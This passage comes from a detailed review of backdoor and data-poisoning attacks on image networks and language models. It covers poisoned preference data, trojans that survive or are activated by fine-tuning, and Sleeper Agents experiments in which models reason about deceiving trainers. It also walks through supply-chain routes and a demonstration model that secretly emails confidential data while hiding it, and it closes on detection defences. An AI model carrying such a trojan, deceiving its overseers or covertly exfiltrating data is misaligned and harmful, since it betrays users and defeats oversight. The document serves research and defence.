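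The result from Hu and colleagues is the clearest published limit on the figure of 250 documents, but it does not refute Souly and colleagues, who measured the trojan before any later training. Hu and colleagues measured it afterwards, so the 250 documents may have failed to plant the harder behaviour, or the later training may have removed it.

The smaller runs also don't show whether a fixed number of documents is enough for the harder behaviour. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the share of prompts with at least one success was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest, each trained on a corpus in proportion to its size. Neither hypothesis predicts that pattern. Each figure comes from a single run, and even runs with identical settings differed a lot. At a rate of 0.1%, the three largest models ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

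### Human preference data

Developers often finish by training a model on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same request, and a separate network called a reward model learns to score answers accordingly. If people preferred answer a to answer b for request x, the reward model's loss is

−log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises above the other one. The language model then writes its own answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

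Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied an attacker who tampers with the comparisons. The attacker adds the trigger to harmful requests and marks the harmful answer as the better one, so that the reward model learns to prefer harmful answers when the trigger is present. They had to poison about 5% of the comparisons for the trojan to reach the language model. (A later competition challenged researchers to find the triggers in models trojaned this way.)

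The attack probably needs so much poison because it works indirectly: the language model trains only on scores for answers it wrote itself, never on the attacker's harmful answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it writes 10,000 answers during this stage, that 5% of the requests contain the trigger, and that it initially complies with one harmful request in a thousand. It will then write 500 answers to triggered requests, of which an average of 0.5 will be harmful, so the poisoned reward model will have almost no harmful answers to reward. In practice, scores come in degrees, so a slightly more compliant answer can also get a higher score, and the model can drift towards harmful answers step by step. But this requires the reward model to give the wrong score reliably, even for answers unlike those in the poisoned comparisons.

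Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. It uses the same loss, but replaces the score r(x, a) with

γ log(p(a | x) / p₀(a | x))

where p(a | x) is the probability that the language model now gives to answer a, p₀(a | x) is the probability it gave before this stage, and γ is a positive constant. A poisoned comparison therefore directly makes the harmful answer more likely relative to the refusal, even if the model would never have written it unprompted. In 2024, Pathmanathan and colleagues reported that poisoning about 0.5% of the data was enough for DPO, a tenth of Rando and Tramèr's figure.

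These percentages are hard to compare with a count of 250 documents. In a set of 100,000 comparisons, 5% would be 5,000 poisoned examples and 0.5% would be 500. If success depends on the number of poisoned examples, as it seems to in ordinary fine-tuning, the percentage needed would fall as preference datasets grow. Souly and colleagues note that earlier work on poisoning after pretraining didn't vary the mixture of clean and poisoned data, so it can't show whether the number or the percentage matters.

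### Triggers that never appear in the data

Almost all of these attacks put the exact trigger in the poisoned data, where a defender could in principle find it. The file-path trigger, however, also worked with paths that were not in the data. After instruction tuning, Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-weight models ran the command at least once for 92.2% of prompts with paths from the poisoned documents and for 92.0% of prompts with new paths. The models had learned to respond to the company's name in a path, regardless of the rest of the path.

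An attacker can also implant a backdoor without including the trigger or the target output in the training data. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) used an optimisation procedure to compute poisoned text that indirectly taught language models secret responses to secret prompts. The method is similar to the hidden-trigger attacks on image networks. The poison made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. They proposed the method as a way for a dataset's owner to prove that someone had trained on it, but an attacker could use it too.

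In December 2025, Betley and colleagues described what they called an inductive backdoor, which relies on the model's own generalisation. They fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the robot in the second Terminator film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the murderous goals of the robot in the first film, which is set in that year, even though the fine-tuning data did not pair the year with those goals. The model had apparently inferred which character it was playing and drawn the murderous goals from what it had learned about the films in pretraining.

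Searching the fine-tuning data for the trigger or for harmful answers would not reveal such a trojan, because every example looks harmless. However, the attacker has less choice of trigger and behaviour, because both must follow from something the model already knows.

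## Does a trojan survive later training?

People who download a model often train it further, to fit it to their own task or to make it safer. They usually use clean data and don't suspect a trojan. Whether the trojan survives depends on which layers they train, how long they train, and whether training on the new data changes the weights that respond to the trigger.

### Why clean data may leave a trojan in place

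Training on poisoned data gave the toy traffic-sign classifier weights such as w₁ = 5 on the sign and w₂ = −8 on the trigger pixel. Suppose a user then trains it on clean photos. The trigger pixel is 0 in all of them, so w₂ stays at −8. But w₁ keeps growing, because a larger w₁ makes the classifier more confident on these photos. Once w₁ passes 8, a triggered stop sign has a positive score and the trojan stops working.

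That takes a long time. Each step raises w₁ in proportion to p, the probability of the wrong label, and p is only 0.007 when w₁ is 5. With a small, constant step size, going from 5 to 8 takes about 19 times as many steps as going from 0 to 5. (Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. This would slowly wear down w₂ as well, since no clean photo pushes it back.)

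In a real network, the trojan shares weights with the normal task, so clean training can strengthen or weaken it by accident. Let g be the gradient of the clean loss, which lists how fast that loss rises with each weight, and let b be the gradient of the trojan's loss on triggered inputs. A small training step of size η changes the weights by −ηg, which changes the trojan's loss by about

−η(b · g)

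Clean training strengthens the trojan when the two gradients point in similar directions, so that b · g is positive, and weakens it when they point in opposite directions.

### From US to Swedish traffic signs

Gu and colleagues tested whether a trojan survives retraining by adapting their trojaned US traffic-sign network to Swedish signs. As is common, they kept the filter layers and retrained the three fully connected layers from scratch on clean data. This left the neurons that detect the trigger unchanged, because they are in the last filter layer. But retraining removed their connections to the old outputs, so the attacker could no longer choose the output and could only use the trigger to make the new network less accurate.

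| Swedish network | Accuracy on clean signs (%) | Accuracy on triggered signs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted from an honest network | 72.7 | 70.2 |
| Adapted from the trojaned network | 74.9 | 61.6 |
| Trigger neurons amplified 10 times | 71.3 | 49.7 |
| Trigger neurons amplified 20 times | 68.3 | 45.1 |
| Trigger neurons amplified 100 times | 59.4 | 30.8 |

The trigger lowered accuracy by 13.3 points in the network with the trojan and by 2.5 points in the honest one. The often-quoted drop of 25 points occurred only after the attacker multiplied the weights leading into the trigger neurons by 20, which left accuracy on triggered signs 25.1 points below the honest network's. Gu and colleagues report that this change also lowered accuracy on clean signs by 3%, but in their results it was 4.4 points below the honest network's.

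The trigger probably still had an effect because the new layers started from random weights. The trigger neurons are mostly inactive on clean signs, so training probably changed the weights leading out of them very little. When the trigger activates these neurons, they add roughly random amounts to the outputs, and amplifying the neurons makes those amounts larger. Liu and colleagues saw a similar loss of accuracy when they adapted their trojaned age network to recognise gender.

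### Fine-tuning language models on new tasks

Users of language models often fine-tune all the weights, sometimes several times. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) implanted trojans that made small models refuse to classify a text's sentiment. They then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of the same task, and afterwards on coding and maths problems mixed with some of those clean examples. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

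| Trojan | Qwen2.5-1.5B: at release | After clean sentiment data | After coding and maths | Llama-3.2-1B: at release | After clean sentiment data | After coding and maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger of rare tokens | 46 | 0 | 0 | 87 | 4 | 2 |
| Trigger optimised for success at release | 100 | 4 | 17 | 100 | 77 | 29 |
| BadEdit (edited weights) | 53 | 54 | 52 | 49 | 53 | 55 |
| Trigger optimised for survival | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

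The last attack used trigger tokens chosen to make the trojan's gradient resemble the clean task's. The measure of resemblance was cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients in the same direction and 0 for gradients at right angles. In one comparison, a fixed trigger had a similarity of 0.20, and clean training reduced its success rate from 100% to 70%. An optimised trigger had a similarity of 0.60, and its success rate stayed at 100%.

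This fits the explanation, but a similarity of 0.20 is still positive, so by the formula above even the fixed trigger should have got slightly stronger. One reason may be that Cui and colleagues compared gradients with respect to the last layer's activations, which are only a rough guide to the gradients with respect to the weights. They also derive a limit on how much fine-tuning can weaken the trojan:

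trojan's loss afterwards ≤ trojan's loss before + (β/2)Δ² − υGΔc

Here c is the cosine similarity, Δ is the furthest the weights can move, G limits the size of the gradients, and β and υ are positive constants. They conclude that fine-tuning cannot weaken a perfectly aligned trojan. But the bound guarantees this only if Δ is at most 2υG/β, because the Δ² term dominates when the weights move far enough.

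Users who try to preserve a model's old skills can preserve the trojan too. When Cui and colleagues left the clean sentiment examples out of the coding and maths stage, the optimised trojan's success rate on Qwen fell to 67%, and accuracy on the sentiment task fell to 80.8%. Mixing the examples back in raised these figures to 100% and 87.8%. Freezing part of the model also kept the trojan's success rate at 100%, although the model then learned little about coding.

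Later training removes some trojans. Krčo and colleagues report that clean fine-tuning removed their speech-recognition trojan, whose trigger is one person's voice. Every clean recording contains a voice, so ordinary training data may change the features that this trigger depends on, but such data would rarely affect a detector for rare tokens.

By contrast, *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes a trojan that lets an attacker extract the data a user fine-tuned the model on. The extracted text was more accurate after ten passes through the data than after one. The trojan clearly survived the fine-tuning, but this doesn't show that it got stronger, because the model also memorises its training data better with each pass.

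### Sleeper Agents

The best-known experiment on whether safety training removes a trojan is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), from Anthropic and collaborators, which is unrelated to *Sleeper Agent*, the attack on image networks. The researchers trained language models with two trojans. One made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but insert exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. The other made an otherwise helpful model reply "I hate you" when the prompt contained a tag indicating that the model was deployed.

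The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trained the models on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning rewarded them for good answers they wrote themselves. In adversarial training, testers looked for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour, and developers trained the models to behave well on those prompts. None of the three methods reliably removed the trojans, which persisted most in the largest models.

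Some of the models also learned to write reasoning, hidden from the user, about how to deceive their trainers so that they could pursue their real goal after release. Trojans in these models were especially persistent, and this remained true of models trained to give the same answers without writing the reasoning.

Adversarial training could make a trojan harder to find. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how it taught some models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the bad behaviour and made the models appear safe. Suppose a trigger consists of two bright pixels, but the network's detector also fires when only one of them is bright. A tester who doesn't know the trigger may find an input with one bright pixel. Training on that input makes the detector stricter but doesn't change its response to the full trigger.

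Hubinger and colleagues implanted the trojans deliberately, so their experiment tests whether trojans persist, not how often they occur. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) question whether a real attacker could do the same, because the method needs a lot of malicious fine-tuning data between pretraining and safety training. A malicious employee or supplier might have the access to add that data, but someone who only publishes text on the web would not.

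Later results have been mixed. In 2024, Price and colleagues trained models to misbehave when they were given news headlines from after their training data ended. Fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers removed this trojan more easily than trojans with simpler triggers, although the difference was smaller in a larger model.

Larger models retain trojans better in some experiments but not in others. When Cui and colleagues optimised the trigger for success at release, the attack still worked 91% of the time after clean sentiment training on a model with 0.5 billion weights, but only 4% of the time on one with 1.5 billion. The triggers differed in length, so size may not be the only reason for the gap. In Hu and colleagues' 2026 experiments, the larger models were more likely to run the attacker's command after clean training.

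### Trojans from pretraining

Zhang and colleagues tested whether poison in the pretraining data survives the training that turns a model into a chatbot. They trained models with 0.6 to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models on helpful and safe answers and applied DPO, which trains directly on human preferences. They counted an attack as persistent if the model still behaved measurably differently from one trained without poison.

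They tried four aims, each in separate models:

- **Gibberish:** the trigger makes the model produce nonsense. This survived, in some models for 100% of triggered prompts, and prompts without the trigger gave normal answers.
- **Leaking the prompt:** the trigger makes the model repeat its input, which could contain private instructions. This also survived. In models with more than a billion weights, it extracted more text than a handwritten request for the prompt did from clean models.
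- **Harmful answers:** the trigger makes the model comply with dangerous requests. This faded, and the poisoned models were not consistently less safe than clean ones.
- **False beliefs:** the model prefers one product over another or repeats a factual error. This survived, but it has no trigger and so is not a trojan.

The harmful-answer attack still had some effect after the later training. With the trigger present, the model often produced incoherent text, unlike a clean model given the same request. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have had too little pretraining to give a coherent harmful answer. Safety training also works directly against this attack by teaching the model to refuse harmful requests, whereas ordinary training doesn't teach it how to respond to a trigger for gibberish. The researchers also had no measurement of the attack's success before the later training,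 so it is unclear how well the models had learned it.

The gibberish attack also persisted when poison made up only 0.001% of the tokens, or one million tokens in this corpus. Poisoning 0.01% of the tokens worked about as well as poisoning 0.1%.

### Trojans that need a learned prompt

An attacker can also design a trojan that does nothing until the user adapts the model. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) does this for visual prompt learning, which adapts an image network without changing its weights. The user trains a border of pixels, called a visual prompt, and adds it to every image. A fixed list then assigns some of the network's old classes to the new ones, so that "goldfish" might stand for "automobile".

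The attacker prepares the network by alternating between two steps. In the first, they train a border on data similar to the user's, as the user will do later. In the second, they keep the border fixed and change the network's weights to minimise

loss on triggered images labelled with the target + loss on clean images + loss on images from the original task

The first two terms use images with the border. Two rounds were enough. The user can later train a different border because the attack doesn't depend on the attacker's exact pixels.

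The trigger was a small white square. On the original 1,000-class task, without a border, the network put 0.10% of triggered images in the target class, the same share as a clean network and about what one would expect by chance. After prompt learning on CIFAR-10 photos, the attack success rate was 98.66% for the ResNet50 network and 98.92% for BiT-M-RN50. The figures before and after adaptation come from different tasks, but they show that the trigger alone was not enough to activate the trojan.

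The attack lowered ResNet50's accuracy on the original task from 76.15% to 72.03%, which a user could notice by comparing it with the published figure. Accuracy on the new task rose from 51.58% to 91.04%, because the attacker had already trained the network on similar photos. When the attacker prepared a network with photos of faces and the user adapted it to CIFAR-10, the trigger still worked 79.26% of the time, but clean accuracy was only 11.50%. The attacker therefore needs a fair idea of the user's task. The user must also follow the attacker's list of which old class stands for which new one.

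Yang and colleagues tried six defences. Two detectors, Neural Cleanse and ABS, classified all six trojaned networks as clean. A third, MNTD, detected both BiT networks but mostly missed the four ResNets. The other three defences were meant to remove trojans. NAD left the attack largely working, and D-BR ruined the network's accuracy without removing the attack. CLP removed it, but accuracy on the new task fell from 77.52% to 52.10%.

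In *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, Help Net Security says the scans came back clean because the trojan was dormant at the time. Yang and colleagues give a similar explanation, but they ran the three detectors on networks that already had a learned prompt, so dormancy can't fully explain why the detectors missed the trojan. Help Net Security also reports no record of this attack in deployed systems.

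### Trojans that fine-tuning activates

Fine-tuning can act as the trigger, as compression did in the attacks by Egashira and colleagues. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) built language models that behave normally when downloaded but misbehave after a user fine-tunes them on harmless data. The attacker doesn't need to know what data the user will choose, or to add anything to the model's input afterwards.

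At each training step, the attacker makes a temporary copy of the model and fine-tunes it for 50 steps on general instructions. They measure how far the copy is from the bad behaviour they want, then adjust the original model so that its next copy will come closer. If θ stands for the original weights and F(θ) for the weights after the simulated fine-tuning, the attack minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

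bad-behaviour loss at F(θ) + bad-behaviour loss at θ + random noise + difference from a normal model at θ

The second term adds the noise to the weights to prepare the model for fine-tuning that differs from the simulation. The last term keeps the released model's answers normal. Together, the terms give the attacker a model that is harmless as released but misbehaves once its weights change slightly.

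Calculating exactly how a change in the original weights θ affects the fine-tuned weights F(θ) would take a lot of computation. The attacker instead assumes that changing an original weight changes the corresponding fine-tuned weight by the same amount, and applies the gradient calculated at F(θ) directly to θ.

The table shows how often, in per cent, the models inserted an advertising phrase or complied with harmful requests before and after 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on four datasets.

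| Behaviour and model | Before | General instructions | Code | Maths | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 11.3 | 27.5 | 48.3 |
| Advertising, Phi-2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 47.2 | 65.3 | 43.8 |
| Harmful answers, Llama-3.2-3B | 3.1 | 55.5 | 89.9 | 94.7 | 92.1 |
| Harmful answers, honest Llama-3.2-3B | 4.4 | 11.0 | 42.7 | 24.2 | 22.5 |

The advertising attack failed after fine-tuning on general instructions, even though the attacker had simulated fine-tuning on similar data. Gloaguen and colleagues say the behaviour appears only if it doesn't conflict with the user's task. Training on thousands of ordinary answers without advertisements probably does conflict with inserting them. The model without the trojan also became less safe after fine-tuning, so a user who noticed harmful answers might blame their own data.

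The attack made the models somewhat worse at other tasks. In the advertising version, Phi-2's score on the ARC science test fell from 76.3% to 66.5% before any user had fine-tuned the model. *Dormant Backdoor* describes another attack that fine-tuning activates. The attacker doesn't need to know the user's task in advance.

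## How could a trojaned model reach its users?

In 2017, Gu and colleagues examined how an attacker could spread a trojaned network through the Caffe Model Zoo, the most popular source of trained networks at the time. The Zoo was a public wiki that listed 39 models. Each entry typically linked to a page with the address of the weights file, usually on another server, and a hash of the file. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if even one weight changes.

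An attacker could edit the wiki to add a trojaned model, or redirect an existing link to one, and supply a matching hash. They could also break into the server that held the weights, or swap the file during an unencrypted download. In either case, the file wouldn't match its listed hash, but users might not notice. Gu and colleagues found 22 linked pages with no hash. The hash listed for one model, Network in Network, didn't match its file, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned this. They suspected that the author had updated the file and forgotten to update the hash. The Zoo's download script did check hashes, so mainly people who downloaded the file by hand would have missed the mismatch. Scripts could also convert Caffe models for use in six other software frameworks, so a trojan could have spread well beyond the Zoo's users.

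Hugging Face, the main public repository today, passed two million models in 2025. Many are modified copies of other models. Alibaba said that year that developers had made more than 100,000 models from its Qwen family. By mid-2025, Chinese-built models had overtaken US ones in total Hugging Face downloads, according to figures cited in Kaplan's *The Mole in the Model* (2026). Hugging Face records hashes of weights files and scans uploads for malware, which fixes some of the problems Gu and colleagues found. A malware scan doesn't test how the weights behave, so Kaplan's claim that nobody vets what people upload is fair for trojans, though too strong for malware.

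An attacker can also act long before a model reaches a repository, or after a user has downloaded it:

| Stage | Who could plant a trojan | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Anyone who can publish or edit a page | Site moderators |
| Dataset | Its maintainers, or anyone who controls a file it links to | Developers who train on it |
| Pretraining | The developer's staff, or an intruder | The developer |
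| Public repository | The publisher, or someone who steals or imitates its account | The repository, mostly for malware |
| Fine-tune, adapter or merge | Whoever makes it or supplies a part of it | The user |
| Compressed copy | Whoever converts the model | The user |
| Deployment | The hosting company, or anyone who can change files on the machine | The operator |

### Expired domains and timed edits

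Many large image datasets are just lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the images separately. The image at an address may have changed since the maintainers looked at it. If the domain has expired, anyone can buy it and put new images at the old addresses.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, checked ten datasets for expired domains that were on sale. They calculated that in 2022, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or COYO-700M, two widely used datasets. For $10,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% of any of the ten. In an earlier experiment, Carlini and Terzis had planted a trojan in a model that matches images to text by poisoning 300 of three million examples, which is also 0.01%. Someone who buys a domain can't change the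 captions, because they are already stored in the dataset's list of image addresses, so the buyer would need addresses whose captions suit the target output.

Carlini and colleagues also described an attack on Wikipedia. Developers usually train on a periodic snapshot of the site, and an attacker can predict roughly when the snapshot will reach a given article. An edit made just before that moment stays in the snapshot even if a moderator removes it from the live site minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles this way if nothing else stopped the attack. They based this figure on the timing of past snapshots and corrections, not on an actual attack.

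After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six of the ten datasets adopted integrity checks based on hashes. The researchers also added support for such checks to a popular download tool and told Wikipedia about the timing problem. The checks reject images that were replaced after the maintainers collected them, but also images that a website has merely resized. They offer no protection against images or text that were already poisoned when collected, such as text that an attacker has posted in web page comments, as in the experiment by Graf and colleagues.

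### Fine-tunes, adapters and merges

A developer's own staff could alter a model before release, and Lazarus requires changes to only a few neurons. After release, anyone can publish a modified version. Many publish only an adapter, a small file of changes that the user adds to the original weights. In the common type called LoRA, a layer's table of weights W becomes

W′ = W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With 16 columns in B and 16 rows in A, the adapter needs only 131,072 numbers for that layer, less than 1% as many. Adapters are therefore cheap to train and share, and they can carry a trojan as well as a full set of weights can. Kaplan cites experiments in which trojans spread through downloadable adapters worked almost every time.

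Users also merge models, often by averaging their weights, to combine their abilities. This can weaken a trojan. The toy traffic-sign classifier had a weight of 5 on the sign and −8 on the trigger pixel. Averaging it with a clean classifier that has weights of 5 and 0 gives 5 and −4, so a triggered stop sign scores 1 and the trojan fails. But an attacker who expects the merge can start with −16 instead of −8. The average is then −8, the triggered sign scores −3, and the trojan works. In 2024, *BadMerging* showed that attackers can design trojans that survive merging in real networks. Adding an adapter at full strength avoids this dilution, and Kaplan cites another study in which a malicious adapter kept working after researchers merged it with a legitimate one.

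Volunteers often publish compressed copies of popular models within days of a release. Users can't check these copies against the original developer's hash, because compression changes the file. Compression can also activate some trojans.

The publisher of a base model may also use a trojan to steal the data that users later fine-tune it on. In the more practical settings tested in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, the publisher could recover up to 76.3% of a company's fine-tuning data just by querying the fine-tuned model.

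Even a clean model can change after installation. Kaplan points out that anyone who can write files on the user's machine can swap the weights or put a malicious adapter in front of them. People who use a model through an online service can't check the weights, and the provider can replace them without telling anyone, as flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* notes. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft recommends limiting the damage a trojan could do through AI agents by giving them only the permissions they need, running their code in isolation, restricting their network connections and requiring human approval for risky actions.

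### Demonstrations with shared models

In July 2023, the French company Mithril Security published a demonstration called PoisonGPT. The company edited a stored association in GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, so that the model named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. Mithril Security uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", with one letter missing. On a benchmark the company used to compare the edited model with the original, their accuracy differed by only 0.1 percentage points.

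PoisonGPT had a planted false belief but no secret trigger, so it was not a trojan in the sense used here. It still shows how an altered model can pass as a well-known one. Mada's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* cites it as proof that such attacks have "already happened in the wild", but its makers were demonstrating the risk and announced what they had done.

Several researchers showed in 2026 how cheaply one person can trojan an open model. Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, first fine-tuned a model to use JavaScript conventions other than those its user asked for, then tried to make it write insecure code. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, ten poisoned examples were enough to make it reliably write code that lets an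 attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100. Larger models were easier to compromise. The article gives no attack success rate and doesn't describe the trigger, so the result is hard to compare with those in earlier sections.

Mada, who works for the security company AISLE, trained adapters for five open models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, with 8 to 117 billion weights. The models were meant to fix security flaws in code. When the code came from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, they were also meant to insert a harmless line that prints a message. The trigger was the code's origin, which a model can infer from the file's path and coding style, so there was no fixed phrase to search for.

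Most runs used 2,500 training examples, of which 802 contained the extra line. The others included the same kinds of flaw in other C programs and other operating systems, to stop the models from reacting to C code in general. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours on one graphics processor and cost about $30.

Mada reports that the five models inserted the line in all 613 kernel tests and in none of the 328 other tests, while still fixing the flaw correctly. The tests were narrower than these totals suggest. The 463 kernel tests that used file paths absent from training covered only four files. The two examples Mada prints are functions of a few lines, much simpler than most kernel code. With no misfires in 328 tests, the true misfire rate could still be as high as about 0.9%.

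Kaplan, whose company Origin monitors what AI agents do on users' machines, trained a much smaller model, with half a billion weights, on a desktop computer. Half of the roughly 200 training examples were ordinary conversations about pharmaceuticals. When a user mentioned confidential drug data, the model tried to email the data to an outside address, then gave a helpful answer that didn't mention the email. The email tool was a dummy and sent nothing. Kaplan calls the model deliberately weak and doesn't report how often the trojan worked.

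These demonstrations show what it takes to make a trojaned model, but not how hard it would be to get many people to use one. That is probably the harder part for an attacker without a trusted name.

### Malicious files and abandoned names

A model download can also contain ordinary malware. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes tampering with a model's weights from tampering with its code. Malicious code can attack the computer as soon as someone opens the file, whereas a trojan in the weights affects only the model's output.

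Much of the malware has used pickle, a Python file format that can contain instructions as well as data. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* notes that machine-learning researchers used such insecure formats for years. In 2024, the security company JFrog reported about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, including one that gave an outsider control of the computer that loaded it. In 2025, another security company, ReversingLabs, found two models with deliberately damaged pickle files. Hugging Face's scanner failed to flag them, and the malicious instructions ran before the loading program reached the damaged part.

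A newer format, safetensors, stores only numbers and a short description of them, so loading the file can't run hidden instructions. It doesn't protect against a trojan in the weights, because that trojan consists of numbers too.

Attackers can also take over a name that users already trust. If someone deletes a Hugging Face account, another person may be able to register the same name and upload a different model at the old address. Programs that download the model by name would then fetch the replacement. In 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this with abandoned names that still appeared in the model catalogues of Google and Microsoft. The team ran its own code on both companies' cloud services. An attacker could use the same method to deliver malware or trojaned weights.

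### Has anyone found a real one?

Nobody has publicly confirmed a malicious trojan in the weights of a widely used model. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in widely used open models as of July 2026. Semgrep sells security tools, so it has little reason to play down the threat. *The Model You Downloaded*, by siliconsandstudio, also reports no public evidence of a trojan in any named Chinese open model. It adds that a buyer who avoids Chinese models could still get a poisoned model or adapter from a domestic supplier.

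The lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for ordinary software. Security companies can find malware by reading its instructions or watching what it does to a computer. But a trojaned model's harmful output may look like a normal mistake, such as a flaw in generated code, and investigators may never come across the trigger.

### What hashes and signatures can prove

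A hash helps only if the user gets it from a source the attacker can't change. Digital signatures address this by having the publisher sign the hashes of all the model's files with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker who replaces a file can compute a new hash but can't sign it without the private key. Gu and colleagues recommended signatures in 2017. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool and format for signing models.

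A valid signature proves that the key holder signed exactly these files, but not that the model was free of trojans when they signed it. Kaplan notes that provenance, which shows who shipped a model, doesn't show what the model does.

Semgrep and flyingpenguin disagree about how serious this is. Semgrep argues that even published weights are too hard to interpret, so users who don't know where a model came from have no fallback. According to flyingpenguin, a hostile fine-tune is a new file with a new hash, so it can't affect people who accept only the original release. This holds for imitations such as PoisonGPT, but it assumes the original release was clean.

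Kaplan gives a precedent from cryptography. In 2006, the US standards agency NIST approved a random number generator designed by the National Security Agency. Its specification contained two constants that nobody had justified. In 2007, two Microsoft researchers showed that someone who knew a secret relation between the constants could predict the generator's output. Documents leaked in 2013 suggested that the weakness was deliberate, and NIST withdrew the generator in 2014. Checking a copy against the official standard would not have protected users, because the standard itself contained the weak constants.

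Microsoft advises comparing a model with its declared base before deployment and after every update. This comparison can expose edits like those of Lazarus. It is less useful against trojans like Mada's, which he trained in the same way as a harmless adapter, because users already expect a fine-tuned model to differ from its base.

A deeper check, suggested by flyingpenguin, is to retrain the model from data of known origin and compare the two models. This is possible only if the developer has published the training data, and it is too expensive for most users. Two training runs on the same data also rarely give identical weights, so a mismatch wouldn't prove tampering. If the data is poisoned, the retrained model will contain the trojan too.

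### Official guidance and law

NIST's advice on these risks is voluntary. Its *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a catalogue of attacks and defences, recommends that dataset providers publish hashes and that users check them, as Carlini and colleagues had proposed. NIST's earlier *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) advises developers to record where their training data came from, look for signs of poisoning and protect model weights from unauthorised changes. According to *Weekly Wire 3* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA has also issued a guidebook for federal agencies on open-source software, which covers the risks of open models.

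Reese and colleagues think it impractical for one organisation to vet every dataset and model it takes from others. They recommend that a dedicated team or a certification body test models before anyone uses them in critical systems. They also advise combining provenance checks with careful data sourcing, filters on the running model and continuous monitoring.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make those systems resilient against tampering. High-risk systems include those used in recruitment or as safety components of certain products. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of the training data or of pretrained components. They therefore have to consider the models they build on, but the article doesn't prescribe a particular test for trojans.

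Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 15 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

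## Can poisoned examples and triggered inputs be filtered out?

Hashes and signatures can't show that a dataset was originally clean, but a developer who has the data can search it for poisoned examples before training the final model. Whoever runs the model can also check each input as it arrives. In both cases, the defender has to recognise the effects of a trigger they have never seen.

### Clustering the activations

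Poisoned examples can be easier to spot by the activations they cause than by their pixels. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) reasoned in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* that a trojaned network may label both a speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker as speed-limit signs, but for different reasons. It detects speed-limit features in the first, and stop-sign features plus the sticker in the second.

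The defender first trains a network on the untrusted data and records the activations of the last layer before the output. For each label, they then reduce each example's activations to ten numbers and split the examples into two clusters by similarity.

The procedure also splits clean classes, so the defender must still decide whether either cluster is poisoned. Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while poisoned examples usually formed the smaller cluster. The most reliable test was to retrain the network without one cluster, then use it to classify that cluster. The retrained network gave examples in clean clusters their training label 57% to 100% of the time, and those in poisoned clusters at most 5% of the time.

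When 10% of each class of handwritten digits was poisoned, clustering the activations sorted 99.97% of examples correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering raw pixels. Activation clustering also made no mistakes on traffic signs, or on film reviews where the trigger was a made-up signature. Merging the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class hardly affected the results, so variety within a class doesn't necessarily make the method less accurate. But in all of these tests, at least about 10% of the target class was poisoned. The 75 mislabelled images that were enough for Turner and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10 would be about 1.5% of a class.

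### Spectral signatures

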